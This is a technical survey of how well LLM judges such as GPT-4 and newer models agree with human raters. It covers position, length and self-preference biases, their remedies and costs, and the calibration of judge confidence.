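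A test of persuasion would need one group of raters who read an argument for the opposite verdict and another who reconsidered without any explanation. Without both groups, the 34% shows that people don't hold many of these preferences firmly, but not that GPT-4 can persuade them to accept a worse verdict.

If the published data include the changed votes, those votes could have raised the agreement figures. In the worst case, GPT-4's original agreement would have been about 77%, and the changes would then have removed a third of the disagreements. An effect that large is unlikely, because agreement was equally high on Chatbot Arena.

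### Does GPT-4 agree with people more than they agree with each other?

Zheng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 agrees with people 85% of the time, more often than people agree with each other (81%). This lead nearly disappears when ties are included. GPT-4 then agrees with people 66% of the time on both turns, while people agree with each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second.

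The table uses the published figures to estimate how a second person, or GPT-4, judges a comparison in which one person has named a winner. It averages the two turns, and its entries could be off by about a point.

| Second rater | Same winner | Opposite winner | No winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 70% | 16% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 70% | 12% | 17% |

GPT-4 picks the same winner as a person no more often than another person does. It picks the opposite winner less often because it more often picks no winner, including in some comparisons where a person would have picked one. This is why GPT-4 agrees with people more often than they agree with each other when ties are excluded.

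Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) designed a stricter comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They hold out one person at a time and check whether the model or that person better matches the remaining people. A model passes if it is shown to be no more than a set margin worse than at least half of the people. They also prove that the best possible judge on this test always gives the majority verdict.

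They applied the test to 120 MT-Bench comparisons that three experts had judged, counting ties and allowing a generous margin of 20 percentage points. GPT-4o did at least as well as the held-out expert in 77% of comparisons, but none of the six models, including GPT-4o, passed against any expert. In a second experiment, on repeated samples of 100 comparisons, GPT-4o came closest when it reasoned before answering, passing against 40% of the experts on average, short of the required half.

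GPT-4o failed this test, so the result doesn't support the claim that it is better than a person. The failure doesn't prove that it is worse either, because each expert judged only about 80 comparisons and there was usually just one other expert to match.

A more recent study, *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), shows a larger lead for the judges. Two people compared each of 175 pairs of conversations. With ties counted, they agreed with each other 47% of the time, while two model judges, GPT-5-mini and Gemma 4, agreed with them 59% of the time on average. The people called a tie in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7% and Gemma 4 in under 1%. If the two people called ties independently of each other, leaving ties out would shrink the judges' lead from about 12 points to about 8. Some of that lead could be chance, because the study compared so few conversations.

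### A person in the judge's place

Some claims that AI judges outperform people concern the cases people disagree about most. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, published in November 2026, tests such claims by treating a person as the judge. Its tasks are all about software and involve rating code summaries, commit messages (short notes describing a change to a program) and the readability of code.

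Three people scored each code summary from 1 to 5. Where all three gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo seemed to be a far better judge than they were. Its alpha with their median score was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python, while the alpha among the three people was close to zero.

The researchers then held out each person in turn and used the other two to determine which summaries were contested. The held-out person had a larger apparent lead than GPT-4-turbo when both were scored on the same summaries against those two people. The person led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while the model led by 0.26 and 0.30.

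The lead comes from how the researchers select the summaries. They count a summary as contested when these raters disagreed about it, so the raters' agreement with each other is bound to be low. Any judge whose scores weren't used in the selection will look better by comparison.

Across all items, the held-out people agreed with the other people more closely than the model judges did in all nine comparisons. The gap was small for how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, where GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.75 and the held-out people had 0.78. The difference on readability could be due to chance.

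This selection effect can't explain why GPT-4 agreed with people more often (85%) than people agreed with each other (81%) on MT-Bench, because Zheng and colleagues didn't select comparisons by how much people disagreed. But it does undermine any claim that a judge is better than people on contested cases, unless a held-out person scored by the same procedure does worse.

### Twenty-one judges on preferences and correct answers

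Another way to separate disagreement among people from judge error is to test better judges. If GPT-4's mistakes cause most of its disagreements with people, a much more capable model should agree with people more often.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026. It used 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench. JudgeBench has 350 pairs of answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, labelled by which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs in which one answer is marked as better. The table gives each judge's agreement with the labels, without ties, and its kappa on the first two benchmarks.

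| Judge | MT-Bench | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 0.484 | 92.0% | 0.782 | 94.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6% | 0.461 | 86.4% | 0.720 | 93.7% |
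| GPT-oss 120B | 83.3% | 0.441 | 85.4% | 0.687 | 94.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.9% | 0.447 | 83.8% | 0.603 | 93.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% | 0.435 | 83.1% | 0.653 | 93.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 81.7% | 0.633 | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% |
| GLM-5 | 83.2% | 0.442 | 80.4% | 0.596 | 92.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.437 | 80.4% | 0.578 | 91.9% |
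| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 75.1% | 0.487 | 90.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1% | 0.432 | 73.8% | 0.466 | 89.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 | 69.6% | 0.372 | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.9% | 0.396 | 67.6% | 0.325 | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 | 65.6% | 0.271 | 85.2% |
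| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% |

The best judge beats GPT-4o by 30 percentage points on JudgeBench but by only two on MT-Bench, where all 21 judges score between 79% and 85%. GPT-4o often failed to recognize the correct answer. Later models make this mistake much less often, but they match the human votes on MT-Bench only slightly more often than GPT-4o did.

The simplest explanation is that the MT-Bench judges are close to the ceiling set by human disagreement, which is somewhere between 81% and 89%. Alternatively, the models' judgments may share a slight bias away from people's preferences, which better reasoning wouldn't remove. If the true ceiling is 89%, this bias could account for up to four points.

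A good MT-Bench score is also weak evidence that a judge can recognize a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B agrees with the human votes more often than GPT-5.4 does, yet it is right in only two thirds of cases on JudgeBench, where guessing would be right in half.

Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the extended reasoning that some models normally do before answering, so these models might score higher in ordinary use. The JudgeBench percentages also seem to exclude pairs the judge called a tie. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher percentage than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa, which would be hard to explain otherwise. Counting those ties as errors would lower Gemini's score to about 92% and GPT-4o's to about 64%, which would barely change the contrast.

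### Why the kappas on MT-Bench are so low

Norman and colleagues call the difference between a judge's percentage and its kappa "kappa deflation". On MT-Bench it is 34 to 41 points for every judge, and they attribute it to agreement by chance. They write that with three equally common verdicts, and so a chance level of one third, agreement of 80% to 85% corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. It doesn't. At 85%, kappa would be

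$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.78.$$

GPT-4o's percentage agreement and its kappa appear to come from different counts. The study defines the percentage as excluding ties, but its appendix lists the possible MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie, so kappa probably includes ties. If chance agreement is one third, GPT-4o's kappa of 0.451 implies about 63% agreement with ties included. About 20 of the 38 points between the percentage and kappa would then come from including ties, and about 18 from correcting for chance.

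The low kappas therefore don't mean that the judges pick winners mostly by luck. GPT-4o's 83.2% agreement without ties corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66 after correcting for chance. Much of the gap between that and the low kappas comes from disagreement about when to call a tie, which is also what people disagree about most.

### Tests of newer judges

Judges newer than those in Norman and colleagues' study don't consistently agree with people more often either. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* also tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on its software tasks. Each agreed with people more closely than the original studies' older judges did in at most four of the nine comparisons.

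Human disagreement can't fully explain the judges' low scores on these tasks. Even on code summaries to which all three people gave the same content score, GPT-5.5's alpha with their scores was only 0.58 for Java and 0.52 for Python, while GPT-4-turbo's was 0.63 and 0.68. The remaining disagreement is the judges' error, which may come from misjudging the summaries or from using the five-point scale differently from people.

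Omar and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash on preferences between models' answers. They took three human verdicts on each item, replaced one at random with the model's, and checked whether agreement within the group, measured by alpha, fell. On MultiPref, three people had an alpha of 0.28, and replacing one verdict with a model's changed it as follows.

| Model replacing one person | Alpha of the group |
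|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.24 |

These differences look small because one of the three pairs in each group is still two people. If a group's alpha is roughly the average of its pairs' alphas, then alpha is about 0.36 between Gemini 3.1 Pro and a person, 0.22 between either version of GPT-5.6 and a person, and 0.28 between two people. A model that answered at random would lower the group's alpha to about 0.09.

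## Controlled tests of GPT-4's judging errors

Agreement figures show how often GPT-4's verdicts differ from people's, but not why. To look for causes, researchers changed one thing about a comparison, such as the order of the answers, and checked whether the verdict changed. In 2023 and 2024 they found that GPT-4 often favored the answer it saw first, sometimes favored longer answers and perhaps its own, and accepted wrong solutions to problems it could solve. Most of these errors can be partly corrected, though this usually requires extra calls to the judge. A 2026 audit found that newer judges differ widely in how much the order of the answers affects them.

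### Swapping the order of the answers

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, with enough randomness that the two answers differed. GPT-4 then compared each pair in both orders. It gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, favored whichever answer came first in 30%, and favored whichever came second in 5%. As judges, GPT-3.5 was consistent in 46% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

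Such pairs are a hard test because the same model wrote both answers, and even people sometimes can't tell which is better. When the answers are this close in quality, a slight preference for one position is enough to decide the verdict. GPT-4 called a tie whenever two answers were identical, but if they differed at all, it could give a reason to prefer either one. For example, when GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B both described business etiquette in Japan, GPT-4 called whichever answer came first more detailed.

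The effect shrinks as the difference in quality grows.

| Answers compared by GPT-4 | Same verdict in both orders | Leaned toward first | Leaned toward second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two by GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 | 67.5% | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B | 73.8% | 23.8% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

How consistent the verdicts were also depended on the type of question. They stayed the same in 86% of cases on math and coding, but in only 42% on writing and 36% on the humanities.

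Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, found the same pattern on an older set of 80 questions. GPT-4 scored each of two answers from 1 to 10, and the higher score won. Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 51% of the questions when its answer came first and on 24% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the result on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna-13B was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, swapping the order changed the result on only 4.

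Wang and colleagues' prompt already told GPT-4 not to let the order of the answers affect its judgment, but such instructions seem to do little. When Zheng and colleagues removed theirs, along with the request for an explanation, consistency on the near-identical answers fell only from 65% to 62.5%, or two questions out of 80. Asking for scores instead of a verdict lowered it to 51%, which may be one reason Wang and colleagues saw so many changes.

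Adding three worked examples of good judgments to the prompt raised consistency to 77.5%, and the verdicts that still flipped no longer favored the first answer. The examples also quadrupled the cost of each call, from just under 4 cents to about 15. The more consistent verdicts were not noticeably closer to people's.

Wang and colleagues tried other remedies on the comparison between Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT. Three of the researchers labelled each question as a win, tie or loss, and the team checked GPT-4's results against the majority label. The costs below are for all 80 questions.

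| Method | Agreement with majority, ties included | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores first, then explanation | 52.7% | 0.24 | $2.00 |
| Explanation first | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 |
| Explanation first, average of six runs in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | $6.38 |
| Explanation first, average of three runs in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 |
| The same, with people judging the 20% least certain cases | 73.8% | 0.56 | $23.10 |
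| One person, on average | 71.7% | 0.54 | $30.00 |

Putting the explanation before the scores takes no extra computation. A model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation that comes after the scores can't influence them. Running GPT-4 with the answers in both orders helped more than running it equally often in one order, but only by about one question.

Most of the increase to 73.8% came from replacing some of GPT-4's results with the majority labels used to score them. In the 16 cases that people judged, the result was the majority label itself, so it was right by definition. GPT-4 must then have matched the majority on 43 of the other 64 questions, or 67%, compared with 62.5% on all 80. The method did pick out harder cases, since GPT-4 had been right on only 7 of the 16. The $30 also pays for only one person, while the majority label takes three.

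### The cost of counting flips as ties

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, recording a tie when the verdict flips, doubles the cost to just under eight cents per comparison. It also discards information, mainly when the assistants are close in quality. GPT-4's verdict flipped in about a third of the comparisons between GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but in almost none between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B.

Suppose a new version of an assistant gives the better answer on 60 of 100 questions. If a third of the verdicts flip, and the flips are spread evenly, the judge records about 40 wins, 27 losses and 33 ties. The new version's lead shrinks from 20 questions to 13, which is harder to tell from chance.

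A tie recorded this way can mean that the answers are equally good, or that one is better by less than the advantage of coming first. Averaging scores over both orders, as Wang and colleagues did, can distinguish the second case from the first. If answer A gets 9 to B's 7 when A comes first, and 7 to B's 8 when A comes second, the strict rule records a tie, but averaging gives A a narrow win, 8 to 7.5. Whether such a narrow win means anything depends on how much the scores vary for other reasons.

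Zheng and colleagues also mention asking only once, with the answers in a random order. Over many comparisons, this gives the same win rate as asking in both orders, recording flips as ties, and counting each tie as half a win. The same number of calls can then cover twice as many questions, which makes this a good way to rank assistants. But it is a poor way to judge a single comparison, because it doesn't show whether the verdict would have flipped. Asking in both orders does, which is why some confidence scores use it.

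### Padding an answer

To test whether judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase the items without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-4 failed in 8.7% of cases, while GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed in 91.3%.

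One question was about the central dogma of molecular biology, and the padded answer defined transcription and translation twice. GPT-3.5 called that answer more comprehensive, but GPT-4 identified the repetition and chose the shorter answer.

GPT-4's 8.7% failure rate reflects two failures in 23 answers, so its true rate on such lists could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The padding was also crude. A judge that detects a repetitive list can still favor an answer padded with true but unnecessary details.

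*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested how GPT-4-turbo's judgments change when a model is told to be concise or detailed. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4-turbo compares each assistant's answers with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4-turbo. The baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when told to be as concise as possible, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Some of this difference may be deserved, because a more detailed answer can be more useful.

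Their remedy is a statistical correction. They fit a formula that predicts how likely the judge is to prefer assistant $m$ to the baseline $b$ on question $x$:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the middle part, $\Delta$ is how much longer the assistant's answer is than the baseline's, $\sigma$ is the spread of such differences, and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the judge's preference. The tanh function levels off, so making a long answer even longer has little effect. The last part accounts for how hard each question is for the baseline.

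The length correction fits the formula to the judge's preferences, then sets the length part to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose the length part for an assistant is 0.7 and the other parts add up to −0.5. The judge then prefers that assistant's answer with probability logistic(0.2), or 55%. Without the length part, the probability falls to logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

The correction greatly reduced the effect of asking for longer or shorter answers, with the baseline model's win rate varying only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The win rate of an original GPT-4 snapshot, whose answers were about half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the two rankings had 38 assistants in common, so an improvement of that size could be due to chance.

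The correction needs no extra calls to the judge, but developers could exploit it by cutting an assistant's answers to a few characters wherever they were likely to lose. The formula would then attribute the losses to length and remove them. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, their win rate was 3.7% before the correction and 25.9% after it. Dubois and colleagues added a penalty that limits how much the formula can attribute to length, which reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. The method also corrects only an assistant's overall win rate, so it can't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

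### GPT-4's own answers

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people gave them. The difference was 25% for Claude-v1, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. Zheng and colleagues consider these results inconclusive because the differences were small, the data were limited, and the judges also favored some other models. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is hard to do.

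Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, used news summaries instead. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the small model Llama 2 summarized 2,000 articles that already had human summaries. Each model then compared its own summary with another summary of the same article, once in each order. The researchers measured each model's preference by the probability it gave to each choice.

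The summaries had no human ratings, but the judges could be compared with each other. If two judges agreed on quality, their preferences for their own summaries would add up to 1. For every pair of models the sum was above 1, so on at least some articles both judges preferred their own summary. Either at least one judge was wrong or the two had different standards, but the sum doesn't show which.

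GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues then labelled each summary with its author's name and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 preferred whichever summary had its own name on it. On the other set, swapping the labels made no clear difference. They also trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and found that the better a model recognized its summaries, the more it preferred them. They did not train GPT-4. They note that other studies, using different tasks, found GPT-4 to be weaker than GPT-3.5 at recognizing its own text and less inclined to favor it.

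Hiding the authors' names is free but doesn't hide a recognizable style. Another remedy is to add a second judge from a different company. Dubois and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge the same five assistants. Mistral Large gave its own answers a win rate 13 points higher than GPT-4-turbo did, but it also gave the other assistants 4 to 10 points more than GPT-4-turbo did. All three judges ranked the assistants in the same order, and both Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large put GPT-4-turbo's answers above their own. Any self-preference was too small to change this order, though it could change the order of two nearly equal assistants.

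### Wrong answers that GPT-4 accepted

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten math questions with answers from LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. They counted a failure when GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Standard | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem first, then judge | 6 of 20 |
| Compare with a reference answer | 3 of 20 |

In one question, a man buys five novels at \$20 each, three history books at \$30 each and two philosophy books at \$45 each, for a total of \$280. One assistant answered \$115 and the other \$295. GPT-4 declared \$295 correct. In its supporting calculation, it correctly worked out \$100 for the novels, \$90 for the history books and \$90 for the philosophy books, but added these up to \$295. When the researchers gave it the question without the assistants' answers, it got \$280.

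GPT-4 could therefore do the arithmetic, but the answer in its prompt biased its last step toward \$295. Solving the problem first doesn't fully prevent this, because both assistants' answers are still in the prompt when GPT-4 judges them. In another case, GPT-4 had to count the whole numbers that satisfy an inequality. On its own, it had correctly found 19. One assistant also said 19, and the other said 20. When judging them, GPT-4 repeated the second assistant's reasoning almost word for word, including its mistake, and chose that answer.

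A reference answer works better because GPT-4 writes it before seeing the assistants' answers. This adds little computation, since the same reference can be reused for every comparison on a question. But it only helps with problems that GPT-4 can solve.

These failures don't necessarily mean that GPT-4's verdicts were wrong. In the bookstore example, both totals were wrong but \$295 was much closer, so a person might well have picked the same winner. The 20 trials also cover only ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, and if GPT-4 fails in one order it is likely to fail in the other.

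Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. Their benchmark, LLMBar, has 419 pairs of answers in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. They adapted 100 pairs from existing collections and built the other 319 to mislead a judge. For many of the misleading pairs, they used a polished answer to a similar instruction as the wrong answer and a weaker model's answer to the original instruction as the right one. They then removed pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly and checked the rest by hand.

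With a simple prompt, GPT-4 chose the right answer in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs and 73.1% of the misleading ones. Two of the researchers, neither of whom had built the benchmark, agreed on 95% of a sample of the misleading pairs, so differences in taste can't explain GPT-4's errors here, just as they can't explain GPT-4o's on JudgeBench.

The simplest remedy was a short list of rules, such as putting the instruction ahead of other qualities, which raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. Having GPT-4 also write its own answer and list what a good one needs raised accuracy to 82.8%, but required two more calls for each instruction. Asking for an explanation before the verdict, in addition to giving the rules, lowered accuracy to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the explanations often focused on the wrong answer's polish. Explaining why one answer seems better may just reinforce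 a first impression, although working through a problem can reveal an error in arithmetic.

They also tried showing GPT-4 its two explanations when its verdicts conflicted and asking for a final decision. Adding this step to the rules raised the share of pairs that got the same verdict in both orders from 91.8% to 97.5%, but accuracy did not improve, going from 83.7% to 83.0%. Zheng and colleagues' worked examples had also made verdicts more consistent but not more accurate.

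### The 2026 audit

Norman and colleagues measured the effects of position and length for all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders. They defined position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first answer won, so a judge with no position bias scores 0. They also measured how often verdicts flipped when the answers were swapped, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well repeated runs of the same judge agreed. They did not include GPT-4o in these last two tests.

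| Judge | Position bias | Flips on MT-Bench | Flips on JudgeBench | Agreement between repeated runs on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 0.992 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 0.988 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 0.932 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.053 | 7.8% | 18.1% | 0.955 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 0.959 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | – | – | – |
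| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 0.977 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 0.958 |

The two most biased judges are also the two most repeatable. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdicts every time, so rerunning a judge with the answers in the same order can't reveal position bias.

GPT-4o's low score of 0.045 doesn't show that it is less biased than GPT-4. If every flip in Zheng and colleagues' tests was a full reversal, GPT-4 would score about 0.11 on GPT-3.5 against Vicuna-13B and 0.01 on GPT-3.5 against LLaMA-13B. GPT-4o's score, an average over many pairs of assistants, lies between the two. A judge can also have a low score but flip often if its flips go in both directions, or if it does worse on harder material. GPT-4o-mini scores almost the same as GPT-4o, yet its verdict flipped on 38% of JudgeBench pairs.

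The bias scores don't quite fit their definition. Without ties, the distance from 0.5 can't exceed half the flip rate, but Qwen 3 8B's bias is slightly larger than its whole flip rate. The scores may count ties as losses for the first answer, or they may be the difference between the two positions' shares of wins. GPT-4o's bias is small either way, but the exact values are hard to compare with those from other studies.

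Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in answer length and the verdict (0.003 for GPT-4o and at most about 0.01 for any judge). They warn that this result comes from a single prompt and doesn't show that length bias is gone. The Arena study *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* still found length among the strongest predictors of differences between GPT-4.1's judgments and people's. A judge can favor longer answers more than people do without any overall correlation, for example if the longer answers in a sample are worse in other ways.

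### How much of the gap each error explains

None of these tests measures how much each error lowers GPT-4's agreement with people in ordinary use. An error's effect depends on how often the situation that triggers it arises, as well as how often GPT-4 fails in it. Nobody has counted how often padded lists like those in Zheng and colleagues' test occur, but if one comparison in 50 had one, an 8.7% failure rate would lower agreement by less than 0.2 percentage points.

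The 2023 Arena results put an upper limit on the effect of position bias. When a visitor picked a winner, GPT-4 picked the other assistant about 11% of the time and neither about 14% of the time. A verdict that flipped when the answers were swapped counted as a tie, so position bias can have contributed only to the 14%, which also includes ties that GPT-4 called in both orders. The other three errors can persist when the answers are swapped and may account for part of the 11%, as may cases where most people would have agreed with GPT-4 rather than the visitor.

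Two of the errors also affect only part of MT-Bench. GPT-4 can favor its own answers in only 5 of the 15 possible pairings of assistants, and only 10 of the 80 questions are in the math category. People often share GPT-4's preference for longer answers, as AlpacaEval's crowdworkers did, so a judge that ignored length completely might agree with people less.

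## Whether a judge's confidence predicts human agreement

Abstaining raises agreement only if a judge is less confident in the verdicts that people would reject. GPT-4 tends to give higher probabilities to verdicts people agree with, although its probabilities are much too high overall. Averaging them over several prompts removes much of this overconfidence and somewhat better separates the verdicts people accept from those they reject. Asking the judge to state its confidence usually works much less well.

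### Calibration error and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE, or calibration error for short) measures how far confidence scores are from the actual rate of agreement. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence, often ten. For each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that match the human label, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts $n_m$ in its bin:

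$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\lvert \text{agreement}_m - \text{confidence}_m \rvert$$

AUROC measures how well the confidence scores rank right verdicts (those that match the human label) above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with 0.6. People agree with eight of the verdicts at 0.9 and five of those at 0.6. The judge is 0.1 too confident at both levels, so its calibration error is 0.1. Pairing each of the 13 right verdicts with each of the 7 wrong ones makes 91 pairs. The right verdict has the higher score in 40 pairs, the same score in 41 and the lower score in 10, so

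$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{40 + 41/2}{91} = 0.66.$$

Lowering every score by 0.1 would reduce the calibration error to zero and leave the AUROC at 0.66. Giving all 20 verdicts a score of 0.65 would also reduce the calibration error to zero, since people agree with 13 of the 20. But the AUROC would fall to 0.5, and the scores would be useless for deciding when to abstain.

AUROC therefore matters more than calibration for selective judging. A higher threshold can correct for scores that are all too high, but no threshold can separate right verdicts from wrong ones with the same score.

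Human disagreement also limits AUROC. In the earlier example, people were unanimous on 58% of comparisons and split 65 to 35 on the rest. A perfect judge that knew these shares would have a confidence of 1 on the unanimous comparisons and 0.65 on the others. All its mismatches with a single person's vote would be on the split comparisons, but about a third of its matches would be too, so its AUROC would be 0.84.

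### The probability of the verdict

The simplest confidence score is the probability the model gives its own verdict. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The logits for A and B, $l_A$ and $l_B$, give two probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{l_A}}{e^{l_A} + e^{l_B}}, \qquad p(B) = 1 - p(A)$$

The larger one is the confidence score. It requires no extra calls to the judge.

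Jung and colleagues tested this score with GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval. Its calibration error was 0.217 and its AUROC was 0.642. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people 72.4% of the time, so if it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 94%.

A judge can give a verdict a high probability and still reverse it when the two options swap positions. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested open models on judging which of two search results is more relevant. When a model's verdict flipped, its confidence was above 0.95 in both orders about 75% of the time. Among verdicts that didn't flip, one model, Gemma, averaged 0.979 confidence when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong. Two close averages can't establish the paper's conclusion that confidence is not a useful sign of reliability, because when nearly all scores are close to 1, small differences between them can still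 rank the verdicts fairly well.

### Confidence stated in words

A judge can also output its confidence as a number in its reply. For GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, Jung and colleagues found that this number was as overconfident as the probability, with a calibration error of 0.215. It was much worse than the probability at ranking judgments by how likely humans were to agree with them, with an AUROC of 0.550.

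A judge's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still fail to separate its correct judgments from its incorrect ones. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested four open judges on MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena. With Llama-3.1-70B on Arena, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the four scores tested, 0.073, but its AUROC was 0.472, where 0.5 is chance. Across all judges and datasets, its AUROC was between 0.450 and 0.502.

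LLM judges state similar levels of confidence however accurate they are. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time and had a calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, of 0.39. Its average stated confidence was therefore at most 89%, the sum of the two, and equal to that sum if it was overconfident at every level. The same sum is between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%.

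*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces overconfidence on factual questions to a small group of components inside the model. These components largely determine the confidence score the model states but respond little to whether its answer is correct. Training models to follow instructions may make this worse.

Two other results are more favorable. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a judge picked which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. It agreed with people on 92.8% of the 69 cases it rated 5, and about as often as chance on those it rated 2 or 3. For each of 490 pairs, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked a judge for the probability that answer A was better and compared this with the probability computed from the logits.

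| Range of the judge's probability for A | Average stated probability | A actually won | Average probability from logits | A actually won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The stated probabilities are informative at both ends of the range but nearly useless in between. They may have done better here than in Jung and colleagues' test because of how the question was worded. A judge asked "How likely is A to be better?" assesses the answers, while one asked "How confident are you?" rates a verdict it has already given. But stated confidence was a poor guide to which verdicts humans agreed with on AlpacaEval and Arena, which are closer to the task of judging chat assistants.

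### Repeated runs and position swaps

Another approach is to run the judge several times and use the share of runs that give the most common verdict as its confidence. This fails if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Tian and colleagues ran GPT-4o ten times on each JudgeBench pair, and the calibration error was 0.47, even higher than for stated confidence.

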